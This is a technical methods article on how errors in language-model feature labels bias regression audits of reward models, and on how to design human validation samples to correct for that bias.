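A labeler and a reward model are often both large language models trained on similar text, so it would be surprising if their mistakes were unrelated. The only direct evidence from an audit comes from Revel and colleagues. They worked out which response GPT-4-turbo favored in each pair from its labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared that with the human choice and with the scores from before and after training on hh-rlhf. These are the results for pairs in which the labels favored one response:

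| Reward model's agreement with the human choice | Share of all pairs | Labeler agrees with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Disagreed before and after training | 18% | 34% |

When both versions of the reward model disagreed with people about a pair, the labeler also disagreed with people about two-thirds of the time. The labeler and the reward model must be responding to something in common on these pairs. If the pairs were simply harder, the labeler's agreement with people should approach 50%, the result of guessing, but it was 34%. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human one.

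The labeler and the reward model could also disagree with the human choice on the same pairs because both are right. Suppose people pick the better response 75% of the time, the reward model and the labeler each do so 90% of the time, and all three err independently. The labeler would then agree with the human choice on 87% of the pairs where the reward model does, and on 30% of the pairs where it doesn't. These rates are close to what Revel and colleagues found, even though the example assumes no shared mistakes. The accuracies are invented, but human choices in this dataset are certainly noisy. Revel and colleagues partly blame that noise, and the many indistinguishable pairs, for the reward model's disagreements with people.

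Indistinguishable pairs are weak support for the human-error reading, though. If two responses are equally good, independent models would agree with each other only by chance. The reading needs pairs with a real difference that people missed. The reward model also tended to disagree with people when the rejected response was labeled eloquent or harmless, but that could mean either that people rejected good responses or that GPT-4-turbo and the reward model overrated the same polished ones.

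If people misjudged the disputed pairs, the labels may be fine, and the reward model really does reward helpfulness. If instead the labeler and the reward model share mistakes, the coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness are probably too large. Careful readers could find out which explanation is right by judging a sample of those pairs without knowing which response people or the models chose.

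### Evidence from other comparisons of models

Studies of other tasks make shared mistakes more plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A better labeler makes fewer mistakes, but a strong reward model is therefore more likely to share the ones that remain.

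*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the study closest to feature labeling. It had several models judge texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria that people had also applied. One of the models, Jev, works like a classifier, returning probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writing no text. Even so, when Jev was confidently wrong according to the human labels, three recent chatbot models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. On the chatbot replies from one dataset, HelpSteer2, agreement between models averaged 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with the human labels averaged 0.31.

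Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noise in the human labels could produce this pattern. The same ambiguity arises in SEAL and in any study that measures models' errors against a single set of human judgments, because a wrong human label makes every model that was right look wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and found that the models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation must come from subtracting the same human ratings from every model's ratings.

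*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is more informative here because its tasks have numerical answers that can be checked. It compared 15 models that made rough estimates of quantities, and found that the errors of two models on the same items correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme items. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per item by only about 5%. At least in that dataset, wrong reference answers were not the main reason the models seemed to err together.

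An auditor might hope to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a labeler from a different model family than the reward model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this for models that judged whether claims were true. Some of their tests used simple classifiers fitted to a language model's internal activations, which is close to how a reward model is built. They break down how often two models both accept a false claim as follows:

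joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the joint error rate rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing families is "largely illusory".

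That conclusion is too pessimistic for an audit that uses regression. The term p₁p₂ is the rate at which both models are wrong by coincidence. These coincidences shrink a feature's coefficient but don't create a false effect. The false effect comes only from the second term, the covariance of the errors, which is proportional to ρ when the error rates are fixed. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 at the same error rates would remove just over a quarter of the false effect, so a labeler from another model family is worth using, though most of the false effect would remain.

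Trusting labels when several labelers agree has similar limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were together equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

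None of these studies compares a labeler with a reward model on the same features, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how large the shared error is in a given audit. But they do make it a poor default to assume that the labeler's errors are independent of the reward model's.

### Halo effects

A labeler can also make related mistakes on different features of the same response. Psychologists call this a halo effect when a general impression causes the mistakes, as when a teacher who likes an essay also scores its spelling too highly. Revel and colleagues may have encouraged this effect by having GPT-4-turbo label all the features of a response in one prompt. The model wrote its answers one after another, so each could influence the next.

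In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays, including Brazilian exam essays scored on five skills. When a model scored all five skills in one request, the scores were more closely correlated than the essays explained, which is called a halo effect. Scoring each skill in a separate request halved this effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained human raters, so reference labels can have it too if the same reader judges every feature in one sitting.

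Irrelevant information can have a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a sentence about Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backing a business model shifted a language model's annotations of it by 12 to 13 percentage points. The comparison included an endorsement by an unknown person.

A halo can lead an auditor's regression to show a penalty for a feature that has no effect on the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on helpfulness, with a slope of 1, and that true helpfulness and true honesty are unrelated. Each has a variance of 1, and each label has an error variance of 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the halo, a general impression of the response that shifts both labels equally but doesn't affect the reward. The regression then gives helpfulness a coefficient of 0.72 and honesty a coefficient of −0.19. If the two labels' errors were independent,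 the honesty coefficient would be 0. With a halo, a high honesty label suggests that the labeler liked the response in general, so the helpfulness label is probably too high, and the regression corrects for this by subtracting part of the honesty label.

If helpful responses also tend to be honest, noise in the helpfulness label raises the honesty coefficient, as in the example with flattery. When the two labels have equally large errors, the false coefficient on honesty is negative if the errors are more strongly correlated than the true features are. For example, it is −0.10 when the correlation is 0.5 between the features and 0.8 between the errors.

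Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, describe a similar reversal in criminal justice. An arrest record depends both on what a person did and on how heavily the police patrol the neighborhood. Of two people with the same record, the one from the more heavily patrolled neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, even if the neighborhood has no effect on behavior. In an audit, a "helpful" label that the labeler awards partly for honesty corresponds to the arrest record.

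If the reward model responds to the same general impression as the labeler, the error is differential and has the opposite effect. If the reward in the example above depends only on the shared impression, rising one point per unit, both labels get a coefficient of 0.21 even though the reward depends on neither feature.

### Can labeling errors explain the penalties for honesty and coherence?

In the audit by Revel and colleagues, honesty had a coefficient of −0.17 and coherence one of −0.38. Several of the errors discussed so far could not produce a negative sign on their own. Random mistakes in the honesty label would normally only shrink its coefficient. Random noise in the label of a rewarded feature that usually accompanies honesty, as helpfulness probably does, would raise honesty's coefficient. A general impression of the response that GPT-4-turbo and the reward model share would also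 raise it.

The negative sign on honesty could come from a halo that the reward model does not share, or from a property missing from the list of features. Length is an obvious candidate, because a long answer contains more statements that the labeler could find false. If GPT-4-turbo labels long answers dishonest more often and the reward model favors long answers, the reward model will appear to penalize honesty. Hedging is another candidate, because Movva and colleagues found that people in hh-rlhf dislike expressions of uncertainty, which a labeler may well count as honest.

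The coefficients from before training on hh-rlhf help narrow this down, because the labels, and therefore M, were the same. Training changed the harmlessness coefficient from −0.85 to 2.09. If noise in the harmlessness label had caused the negative honesty coefficient, the honesty coefficient should have changed sign too. It was −0.26 before training and −0.17 after, so its cause must be something both versions of the reward model share. Both reward helpfulness and eloquence, so a halo linking either label to the honesty label could explain it. So could a preference for length in both versions, or a small but real penalty for honesty.

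Coherence did change sign, from 0.23 to −0.38, in the opposite direction to harmlessness. If harmless responses are usually coherent, random noise in the harmlessness label would have moved the coherence coefficient the other way. The change fits a halo between the two labels, but it also fits random noise if harmless responses are often less coherent than others with similar labels, which is quite possible in this dataset. Revel and colleagues print an example in which a user asks about shooting holes in a Chinese flag, and one of the replies is harmless but makes little sense, because it tells the user to stop asking questions about the United States government.

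A rough calculation shows that the size of the change is also plausible. Suppose coherence has a constant true effect of 0.055, and each point of reward for harmlessness lowers coherence's naive coefficient by 0.21. The naive coefficient would then be 0.23 before training and −0.38 after. But two adjustable numbers can always reproduce two coefficients, so the match doesn't prove this explanation. Training may really have taught the reward model to prefer less coherent responses.

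An auditor could check where the penalty for honesty comes from, without new labels, by regressing the reward model's scores on one label at a time. In the pairs people compared, GPT-4-turbo labeled the chosen responses as honest more often than the rejected ones, and it did the same for coherence. The reward model usually agrees with people, so it may well give higher scores to responses with either label. If the coefficient for honesty is positive when honesty is the only feature in the regression but negative when the other 18 are included, the penalty comes from adjusting for those features, and its sign is only as trustworthy as their labels.

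## How accurate are automatic labels, and does the choice of labeler change the result?

How much an auditor can trust a label depends on the feature being labeled. A short program can count the words in a response exactly and detect lists, headings and bold text almost as well. Eloquence, honesty and sycophancy require a labeler's judgment because such a program can't apply their definitions, and two careful readers may judge the same response differently.

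Refusals fall in between. Most are obvious, but they come in several kinds, and people react to them differently. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found separate features for refusing a request, cautious and noncommittal framing, and a generic one-sentence refusal. Their estimated effects on the win rate were −31, −21 and −8 percentage points, respectively. The coefficient on a single "refusal" label therefore depends on which of these the labeler counts.

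Revel and colleagues also gave GPT-4-turbo more precise instructions for some features than for others. They defined a refusal as declining to comply with the user's request, and coherence as freedom from logical errors and contradictions. They didn't define eloquence, helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which left GPT-4-turbo to interpret those terms.

Biases in reward models show a similar split. *One Bias After Another* reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position by removing linear directions from the models' internal representations. This method did not work well on sycophancy, which suggests that sycophancy is not one simple property of a text.

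### Measured accuracy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports recent accuracy figures for sycophancy labels. The grader is a language model with detailed instructions for flagging inappropriate agreement, meaning a response that validates a claim when it should correct or qualify it. It first assesses whether the user's claim is valid, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

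Three of the researchers labeled 299 responses by hand, and the grader matched their majority label on 92% of them. It flagged all 131 responses with inappropriate agreement and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 168, so its sensitivity was 1.00 and its specificity 0.86. Its false-alarm rate of 14% is far above the 0.3% to 2.3% in Farahat's job postings, where the labeler looked for remote work, a more concrete feature.

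In this test, 44% of the responses had the feature. Under Aigner's formula, an audit with that prevalence would measure a true effect of 1.0 as 0.85. If only 5% of the responses had the feature, the same grader would wrongly flag nearly three responses for every one it flagged correctly, and the measured effect would fall to 0.27.

The grader made more mistakes where people disagreed. It matched the majority on 93% of responses when the three readers were unanimous, and on 79% when they split two to one. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels.

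Tone seems harder to label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had Claude 4.5 Opus write messages that press a chatbot to agree, each using an assigned tactic. Two other models then labeled 210 of the messages without seeing the assigned tactics. Both found clear flattery in 87% of the messages meant to flatter, but clear hostility in only 7% of those meant to be hostile. Claude may have written few hostile messages. Still, the two models picked the same dominant tactic for only 45% of the 210 messages, partly because many messages mixed several tactics.

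### Agreement between labelers

Revel and colleagues checked GPT-4-turbo's labels by giving the same task to two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, on a random 1% of the dataset (about 1,600 pairs). They report large agreement on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On sentiment and eloquence, the labels could be "entirely uncorrelated". They say these results should raise questions about the quality of the labels.

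High agreement on harmlessness is weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-4-turbo labeled about 92% of responses harmless, so a second labeler that assigned "harmless" at random at the same rate would match it 85% of the time. Chance agreement would be 72% for coherence and 62% for helpfulness, so the three features rank in the same order as in the agreement that Revel and colleagues describe. A measure that subtracts chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, avoids this problem.

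The lack of correlation on eloquence is more informative. If two labelers make independent errors, then

correlation between their labels = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

This can be zero only if at least one of them doesn't detect the feature at all. The small models are more likely to be failing, because GPT-4-turbo's eloquence label has a large and precisely estimated coefficient, so it tracks something the reward model rewards. But the coefficient can't show whether this is eloquence, length or a generally polished style. This matters because Revel and colleagues list eloquence and sentiment among the five features that drive rewards most.

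Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B are far weaker than current models, and current labelers may agree more on eloquence. However, a study of jobs and AI, described below, found that newer models do not always agree on matters of judgment.

### Do the names fit the features?

In WIMHF, the relevant accuracy is how well a feature's name fits its calculated value, which Movva and colleagues measure with a score called fidelity. For each proposed name, GPT-5-mini reads 300 response pairs in which the feature is active and labels each pair +1, −1 or 0, depending on which response fits the name better. Fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues try five names per feature, keep the one with the highest fidelity, and discard the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

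With 32 features, they divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 32 (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.0016. The test statistic for a correlation r over n pairs is

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 300 pairs, t has to reach about 3.19, so r has to reach about 0.18. At that correlation, labels based on the name explain only 3% of the variance in the feature's value. The correction also doesn't account for the choice among five names. Counting all 160 names would raise the minimum r to about 0.21.

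A significance test checks whether a correlation differs from zero, not how large it is. If Movva and colleagues had used 3,000 pairs instead of 300, a name with a correlation of 0.06 would have passed the test.

Most names probably exceed the minimum fidelity. The paper's appendix gives a mean fidelity of 0.33 across the seven datasets, with an average of 19.6 of 32 features passing. This mean seems to include the features that failed, because a weaker method in the same comparison has a mean of 0.13, which is below the passing mark. If the failed features had correlations between 0 and 0.18, those that passed averaged between 0.42 and 0.54. At a correlation of 0.5, a name accounts for a quarter of the variance in its feature. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a label with three possible values can't fully match a continuous value, and GPT-5-mini also makes mistakes.

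The results tables list each feature's effect and prevalence but not its fidelity, so readers cannot tell whether "refuses user's request" passed the fidelity check narrowly or easily. Three outside researchers saw 47 features and rated all of them interpretable, but they judged whether each name was clear, not whether it matched the feature's values.

In another check, Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of hh-rlhf with a different embedding model and matched each feature to its nearest counterpart. They describe the matches as very similar, and most are. But they matched one feature about not giving instructions for a "harmful or rude action" with one about responding briefly and without specific details. An auditor going by these labels would read a positive coefficient on the first as a preference for safety, and on the second as a preference for short answers.

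### When the labeler changes the result

Disagreement between labelers is a problem for an audit if it changes the coefficients. Duan and Pelger tested whether it does in a regression of stock returns on the sentiment of the previous month's news headlines. Their twelve labelers each paired one of four GPT models with one of three prompts. On 11,889 headlines with human labels, accuracy ranged from 75% to 86%. The coefficient on sentiment ranged from 0.083 to 0.226, a factor of 2.7.

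The more accurate labelers did not give larger coefficients. The most accurate, GPT-5 mini with a prompt to judge as a professional investor, gave 0.144, while the least accurate, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, gave 0.203. If all the errors had been random, the least accurate labels should have shrunk the coefficient most. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, an auditor who picks a labeler for its accuracy can't assume that labeler's coefficient is closest to the truth.

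In another case, the labeler changed the sign of an estimate. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) studied scores for how exposed occupations are to AI, which researchers often get by asking a language model, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* Frontier models given the same tasks and instructions agreed as little as 57% of the time. The share of occupations rated highly exposed ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*.

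When Yin and colleagues used the scores in regressions, the coefficients for individual workers varied in size by a factor of 2.4. The estimates for counties went from significantly negative with one labeler to positive but insignificant with another. The choice between these two labelers would therefore have determined whether a researcher reported an effect, although the insignificant estimate is not evidence of an opposite effect.

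How a feature is measured can matter as much as which model labels it. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that a model judge labeled as endorsing the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. When endorsement was instead measured by the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the author, the difference was only 15 characters, and its 95% interval just included zero.

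Both results may be right, since a model's open replies can be more favorable than its verdicts. But the judge may also have mislabeled short, supportive replies as endorsements because they had little room for criticism. If labels depend on length in this way, an audit would make a reward model that favors long answers seem to penalize endorsement.

The definition of sycophancy matters too. Sharma and colleagues found that agreeing with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of human choices in hh-rlhf. Agreement is only sycophantic, though, if the user's claim doesn't deserve it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used their grader, running on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to sort the claims in three preference datasets by validity. The third dataset, Community Alignment, collects choices from people in five countries. For each kind of claim, the table gives the share of pairs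 in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points:

| Claim | hh-rlhf | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

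Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits hh-rlhf fairly well, since people there favored agreement much more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. An audit that labels agreement but not whether the claim is valid could mistake a preference for correct answers for a preference for flattery. The conclusion fits LMArena less well, because its largest figure in the table is for invalid claims, as would be expected from sycophancy.

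Replacing the grader with either of two other models did not change the direction of the overall preference. In this case, the feature's definition affected the conclusion more than the choice of model did.

### Random variation and systematic error

A language model can give different labels to the same response on different runs, because it normally picks its words partly at random. Duan and Pelger separate this variation from errors that persist:

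label = true feature + systematic error + run-to-run noise

The systematic error stays the same whenever the same model labels the same text with the same prompt, while the noise changes with each run. The noise by itself is nondifferential, because for a given text it is unrelated to the reward, but the systematic error may be differential.

Running the labeler several times and taking the majority answer removes much of the noise but none of the systematic error. These are the results for the labeler from the running example, where the true effect is 1.0:

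| Share of a single run's mistakes that recur in every run | Naive coefficient, one run | Naive coefficient, majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Half | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An auditor can't tell which row applies from the error rates of a single run. Labeling a few hundred responses several times is inexpensive and shows how much of the error is noise. But labels that agree across runs may still be wrong.

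Revel and colleagues ran GPT-4-turbo at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model choose its most probable answer. This has roughly the same effect as taking the majority answer from many runs, so most of the remaining errors in their labels are probably systematic. Repeating the labeling at the same setting would not reveal or remove these errors.

Combining different labelers can remove some systematic error, because some of that error is specific to one model or prompt. In Duan and Pelger's data, changing only the prompt altered about 12% of a model's labels. The twelve coefficients averaged 0.16, and combining the labelers with equal weights gave 0.187. An estimate corrected with human labels was 0.312. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.01 to 0.61, and includes all twelve original coefficients. If 0.312 is about right, though, combining the labelers moved the estimate only about a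 sixth of the way from 0.16 to 0.312.

Adding models can also make labels worse, because a weak labeler can outvote a better one. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, 2024) passed items on which the first model had low confidence to other models. Combining their answers sometimes improved label quality and sometimes reduced it.

Yin and colleagues recommend that studies using AI-generated exposure scores report results from several models, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. In a reward-model audit, this would mean reporting each labeler's coefficients separately. Wide differences would show that at least some of the coefficients are wrong, though labelers that agree may still share a mistake.

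## How should a subsample be checked by people?

People have to read some of the responses to find the mistakes that all the automatic labelers share, because rerunning a labeler or adding others does not reveal them. The responses that get a reference label as well as an automatic one make up the validation subsample. What an auditor can learn from it depends on which responses it contains and what the readers know while they read.

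### What the checked responses have to show

The subsample has to reveal both false alarms and misses, because each puts responses into the wrong group. It also has to show whether mislabeled responses get unusually high or low rewards, since errors correlated with the reward can bias a coefficient in either direction. If the regression has several features, the auditor also needs the covariance of each true feature with the labels of the others, which appears in the Cov(W, X) term of the formula for the mixture matrix.

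Each of those entries combines one true feature with one automatic label, and every response already has automatic labels. Readers can therefore check honesty on one set of responses and helpfulness on another, which also reduces halo effects. But corrections that allow errors to depend on the reward generally require readers to check every feature on the same responses.

When the regression compares responses within pairs, readers should check both responses in a pair, including pairs with matching labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the labeler gave both responses the same label in about 716 pairs, but the responses actually differed on the feature in roughly 30 of those.

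### Internal and external samples

A validation sample can be internal, drawn from the responses under audit, or external, drawn from another dataset, such as a public collection that other researchers have already labeled for sycophancy. External samples save work but often lack rewards. Without rewards, auditors can estimate the automatic labeler's sensitivity and specificity but can't check whether its errors vary with the reward. Those estimates are enough for corrections based on error rates if the errors are nondifferential and the rates also hold for the responses under audit. An internal sample with rewards also allows corrections that use the differences between human and automatic labels, which work even if the errors vary with the reward.

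In an audit of reward scores, the auditor can supply the missing outcomes by running the reward model on the borrowed responses, but this does not work for human choices. A harder problem is that the labeler may behave differently on another dataset. In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) distinguish two assumptions, either of which would let an auditor use an external sample. The first is that the labeler's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both datasets. The second is that the share of flagged responses that really have the feature is the same in both datasets, as is the share of unflagged responses that have it. If the feature's prevalence differs between the datasets, both assumptions can hold only for a perfect labeler.

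Suppose the labeler from the running example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both datasets, but 30% of the external responses are flattering, compared with 10% of the audited ones. Then 77% of flagged responses are flattering in the external sample, but only 47% are in the audited data. An auditor who assumed that a response with a given label was equally likely to be flattering in both datasets would estimate the prevalence in the audited data at 20%, twice the true figure. The auditor's correction would raise the naive coefficient from 0.45 to only 0.65, instead of 1.0.

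Dell and Rambachan suggest assuming that error rates are stable when the true value causes the measurement, as when a burned field changes a satellite image. A labeler that detects flattery from the text fits this case. But error rates can vary even within one dataset. When Farahat divided the LinkedIn job postings into ten groups, the labeler missed 50% of the remote jobs in one group and 75% in another.

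### A labeler that passes the usual check

Researchers often validate a labeler by reading a sample of the records it flagged and calculating the share that are right, which is the labeler's precision. Farahat's study shows how a labeler can have excellent precision and still produce a badly biased coefficient.

The regression estimated how much more remote jobs pay, using 35,618 postings that stated a salary. Qwen-2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, read each title and description and flagged the jobs it judged fully remote. The regression then compared the pay of flagged and unflagged postings within each of the ten groups. Postings in the same group had similar chances of being flagged, given their industry, experience level and type of work.

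Most of the apparent false alarms were correct, so about 95% of the flagged postings were remote according to their text. Farahat puts the false-alarm rate below 1% in every group. The labels would therefore have passed a check of precision.

However, the model missed 2,637 of the 4,787 jobs that employers had marked as remote, or 55%. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The model tended to catch short postings that said at the top that the job was remote, and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The misses lowered average pay in the flagged group and raised it in the unflagged group. The naive estimate of the pay gap was 0.086 in log pay, or about 9%. A correction based on 650 checked postings raised it to about 0.14, or 15%, so the naive estimate was nearly 40% too low.

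Farahat also tested which errors did the damage by repairing one kind at a time, with the employers' tick-boxes as the truth:

| Labels in the regression | Estimated pay gap (log pay) |
|---|---|
| Employers' tick-boxes | 0.150 |
| Model's labels | 0.086 |
| Model's labels without the false alarms | 0.077 |
| Model's labels without the misses | 0.153 |
| As many misses in each group, but chosen at random | 0.128 |

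Removing the misses eliminated the bias, but removing the false alarms didn't reduce it. About a third of the bias came from the number of misses, and the rest came from the missed jobs being better paid.

The 55% overstates how badly the model read, because about half of the missed postings didn't mention where the work took place and only 27% said that the job was remote. Features in a reward-model audit are usually properties of the text itself, so fewer misses should be due to missing information. The corrected estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.19 and includes the naive estimate. The regression on the tick-boxes, which the correction did not use, is better evidence that the naive estimate was too low.

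The same thing could easily happen with rewards. Reward models often favor long answers, and a labeler may overlook one flattering sentence in a long answer. In the running example, suppose the 60 flattering responses the labeler missed score 0.5 points higher, on average, than the 240 it caught. The true effect of flattery is still 1.0, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but the naive coefficient falls from 0.69 to 0.58.

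False alarms sometimes cause more bias than misses. Farahat calculates that with random errors and a prevalence of 3%, misses cause half the bias only if they outnumber false alarms by about 33 to one. But suppose the labeler misses half of the true cases, and the missed cases differ from the caught ones by a quarter of the true effect, in the direction seen on LinkedIn. Then misses cause half the bias when there are about three for every false alarm.

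An auditor can't tell which situation applies without reading unflagged records. In a study of remote work in San Diego, Battaglia and colleagues drew 1,000 postings at random but read only the 26 that their classifier had flagged, nine of which were not remote. Christensen and Hansen (2026), in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, defend reading only the flagged postings as part of a method for researchers without extensive validation data. This approach is valid under their assumptions, but checking those assumptions would require reading from the 974 unflagged postings.

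### Choosing which responses to read

Random samples are inefficient when the feature is rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses have the feature, the labeler from earlier (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.99) flags 179 responses, 80 of them correctly. It misses 20 cases among the other 9,821.

A random sample of 500 contains about five true cases, including about one that the labeler missed, but more than a third of such samples contain no miss. If readers find five cases and the labeler caught four, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 38% to 96%. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives a similar example from medical records. If 2% of patients have a disease and an algorithm catches nine of the ten cases in a random sample of 500, the interval runs from 60% to nearly 100%.

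The alternative is to divide the responses into strata and read a larger share of those where errors are likely. The flagged responses form one stratum. The unflagged ones need dividing as well, perhaps with a second prompt that flags anything doubtful. Suppose this prompt picks out 500 more responses, which include 16 of the 20 misses:

| Stratum | Responses | With the feature | Read | True cases read, on average | Responses each reading stands for |
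|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 179 | 80 | 120 | 54 | 1.5 |
| Doubtful | 500 | 16 | 120 | 4 | 4.2 |
| All others | 9,321 | 4 | 260 | 0.1 | 36 |

With the same 500 readings, people now see about 58 true cases instead of five. They see far too many for the sample to represent the dataset, so the auditor has to weight each reading by the number of responses it stands for. If π is the chance that a response had of selection, then

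π = responses read in the stratum / responses in the stratum

estimated average = (1/N) × sum over checked responses of (value / π)

N is the number of responses in the whole dataset. The value can be the reference label, the difference between the reference label and the automatic one, or that difference multiplied by the reward. If readers find 54 cases among the flagged responses, four among the doubtful ones and none elsewhere, the estimated total is 54 × 1.49 + 4 × 4.17, or about 97. Without weights, 58 cases in 500 readings would give an estimated prevalence of 12% instead of 1%.

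The standard error of the estimated total is about 15 cases, compared with 43 for the random sample. A random sample would need more than 3,000 readings to match this precision.

The largest stratum remains a problem, however. When n readings turn up no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the rule of three). With 260 readings the limit is 1.2%, or about 107 hidden cases, which is more cases than the whole dataset contains. Farahat faced this problem with 28,500 unflagged postings that contained no keyword for remote work. None of the 336 that were read was remote, which limits the hidden share to 0.9%.

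The number of readings in the table roughly follows Neyman's rule, which gives the most precise total for a fixed budget:

readings in a stratum ∝ responses in the stratum × standard deviation of the value there

An auditor does not know these standard deviations in advance, so Farahat recommends estimating them from a pilot of 150 to 300 readings, then doing a second round in the strata that most need more readings. For strata where the pilot found no errors, the rule of three gives a nonzero error rate to use, because a rate of zero would exclude those strata from the second round. Duan and Pelger likewise concentrate human labels where the automatic ones are least reliable. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), stratifying saves the most readings when a model predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

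Every response needs some chance of being selected for checking. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, warn against the common practice of checking only texts that contain certain keywords. Texts without those keywords then have no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct for their absence, and the labeler may well make different mistakes on them.

Weights are especially important when the strata depend on the automatic label. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* shows that if the label's errors are related to the outcome, an unweighted analysis is biased even if it controls for the label, but a weighted analysis remains valid.

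An auditor should choose the correction method before choosing the sample, because stratified sampling does not suit every method. In simulations with waist size as a stand-in for abdominal fat, *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* found that stratifying made regression calibration slightly more efficient, but with more bias and less reliable confidence intervals. The paper recommends random samples for regression calibration.

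The size of the subsample limits the precision of the corrected estimate, however many responses the labeler processes. In Farahat's simulations, reaching a standard error of 0.03 in log pay required 2,100 to 3,000 human readings with the original labels. About 1,500 were enough after a simple rule about job locations raised the share of remote jobs detected from 45% to 72%. Halving the standard error requires about four times as many readings.

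### How the readers should work

Readers who know the outcome may let it influence their labels. Farahat first read 200 postings with the salary visible and later reread them with it hidden. The share labeled "remote" rose about three times as steeply with pay when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes barely excludes zero, so the evidence is suggestive, but hiding the outcome takes little effort.

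In a reward-model audit, it is easy to hide the reward score from the people checking the subsample, because the score does not appear in the text they read. The auditor should also hide the automatic label, the stratum and which response people preferred, and shuffle the responses. Readers will still notice that an answer is long or polished, and may guess that it scored well.

If the auditor needs to hide something in the text, they should remove as little as possible. Farahat initially deleted whole sentences that mentioned pay, which also removed the information about remote work in 6% to 12% of postings.

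At least two readers should label each response independently and note the words that decided the label. In Farahat's study, Farahat and a language model, Claude, agreed on only 67% to 73% of job postings. Most disagreements were about the definition, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote. A written rule settled these cases. This is better than deciding each case separately because the same kind of response always gets the same label. For flattery, the rule might have to specify whether "Great question!" counts.

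A language model is convenient for a first reading but is a poor independent check, because it may make the same mistakes as the labeler and the reward model. Farahat checked a random sample of 38 postings that Claude had judged on-site or uninformative, and overturned none of the judgments that affected remote status. By the rule of three, Claude could still have been wrong on up to 8% of such postings.

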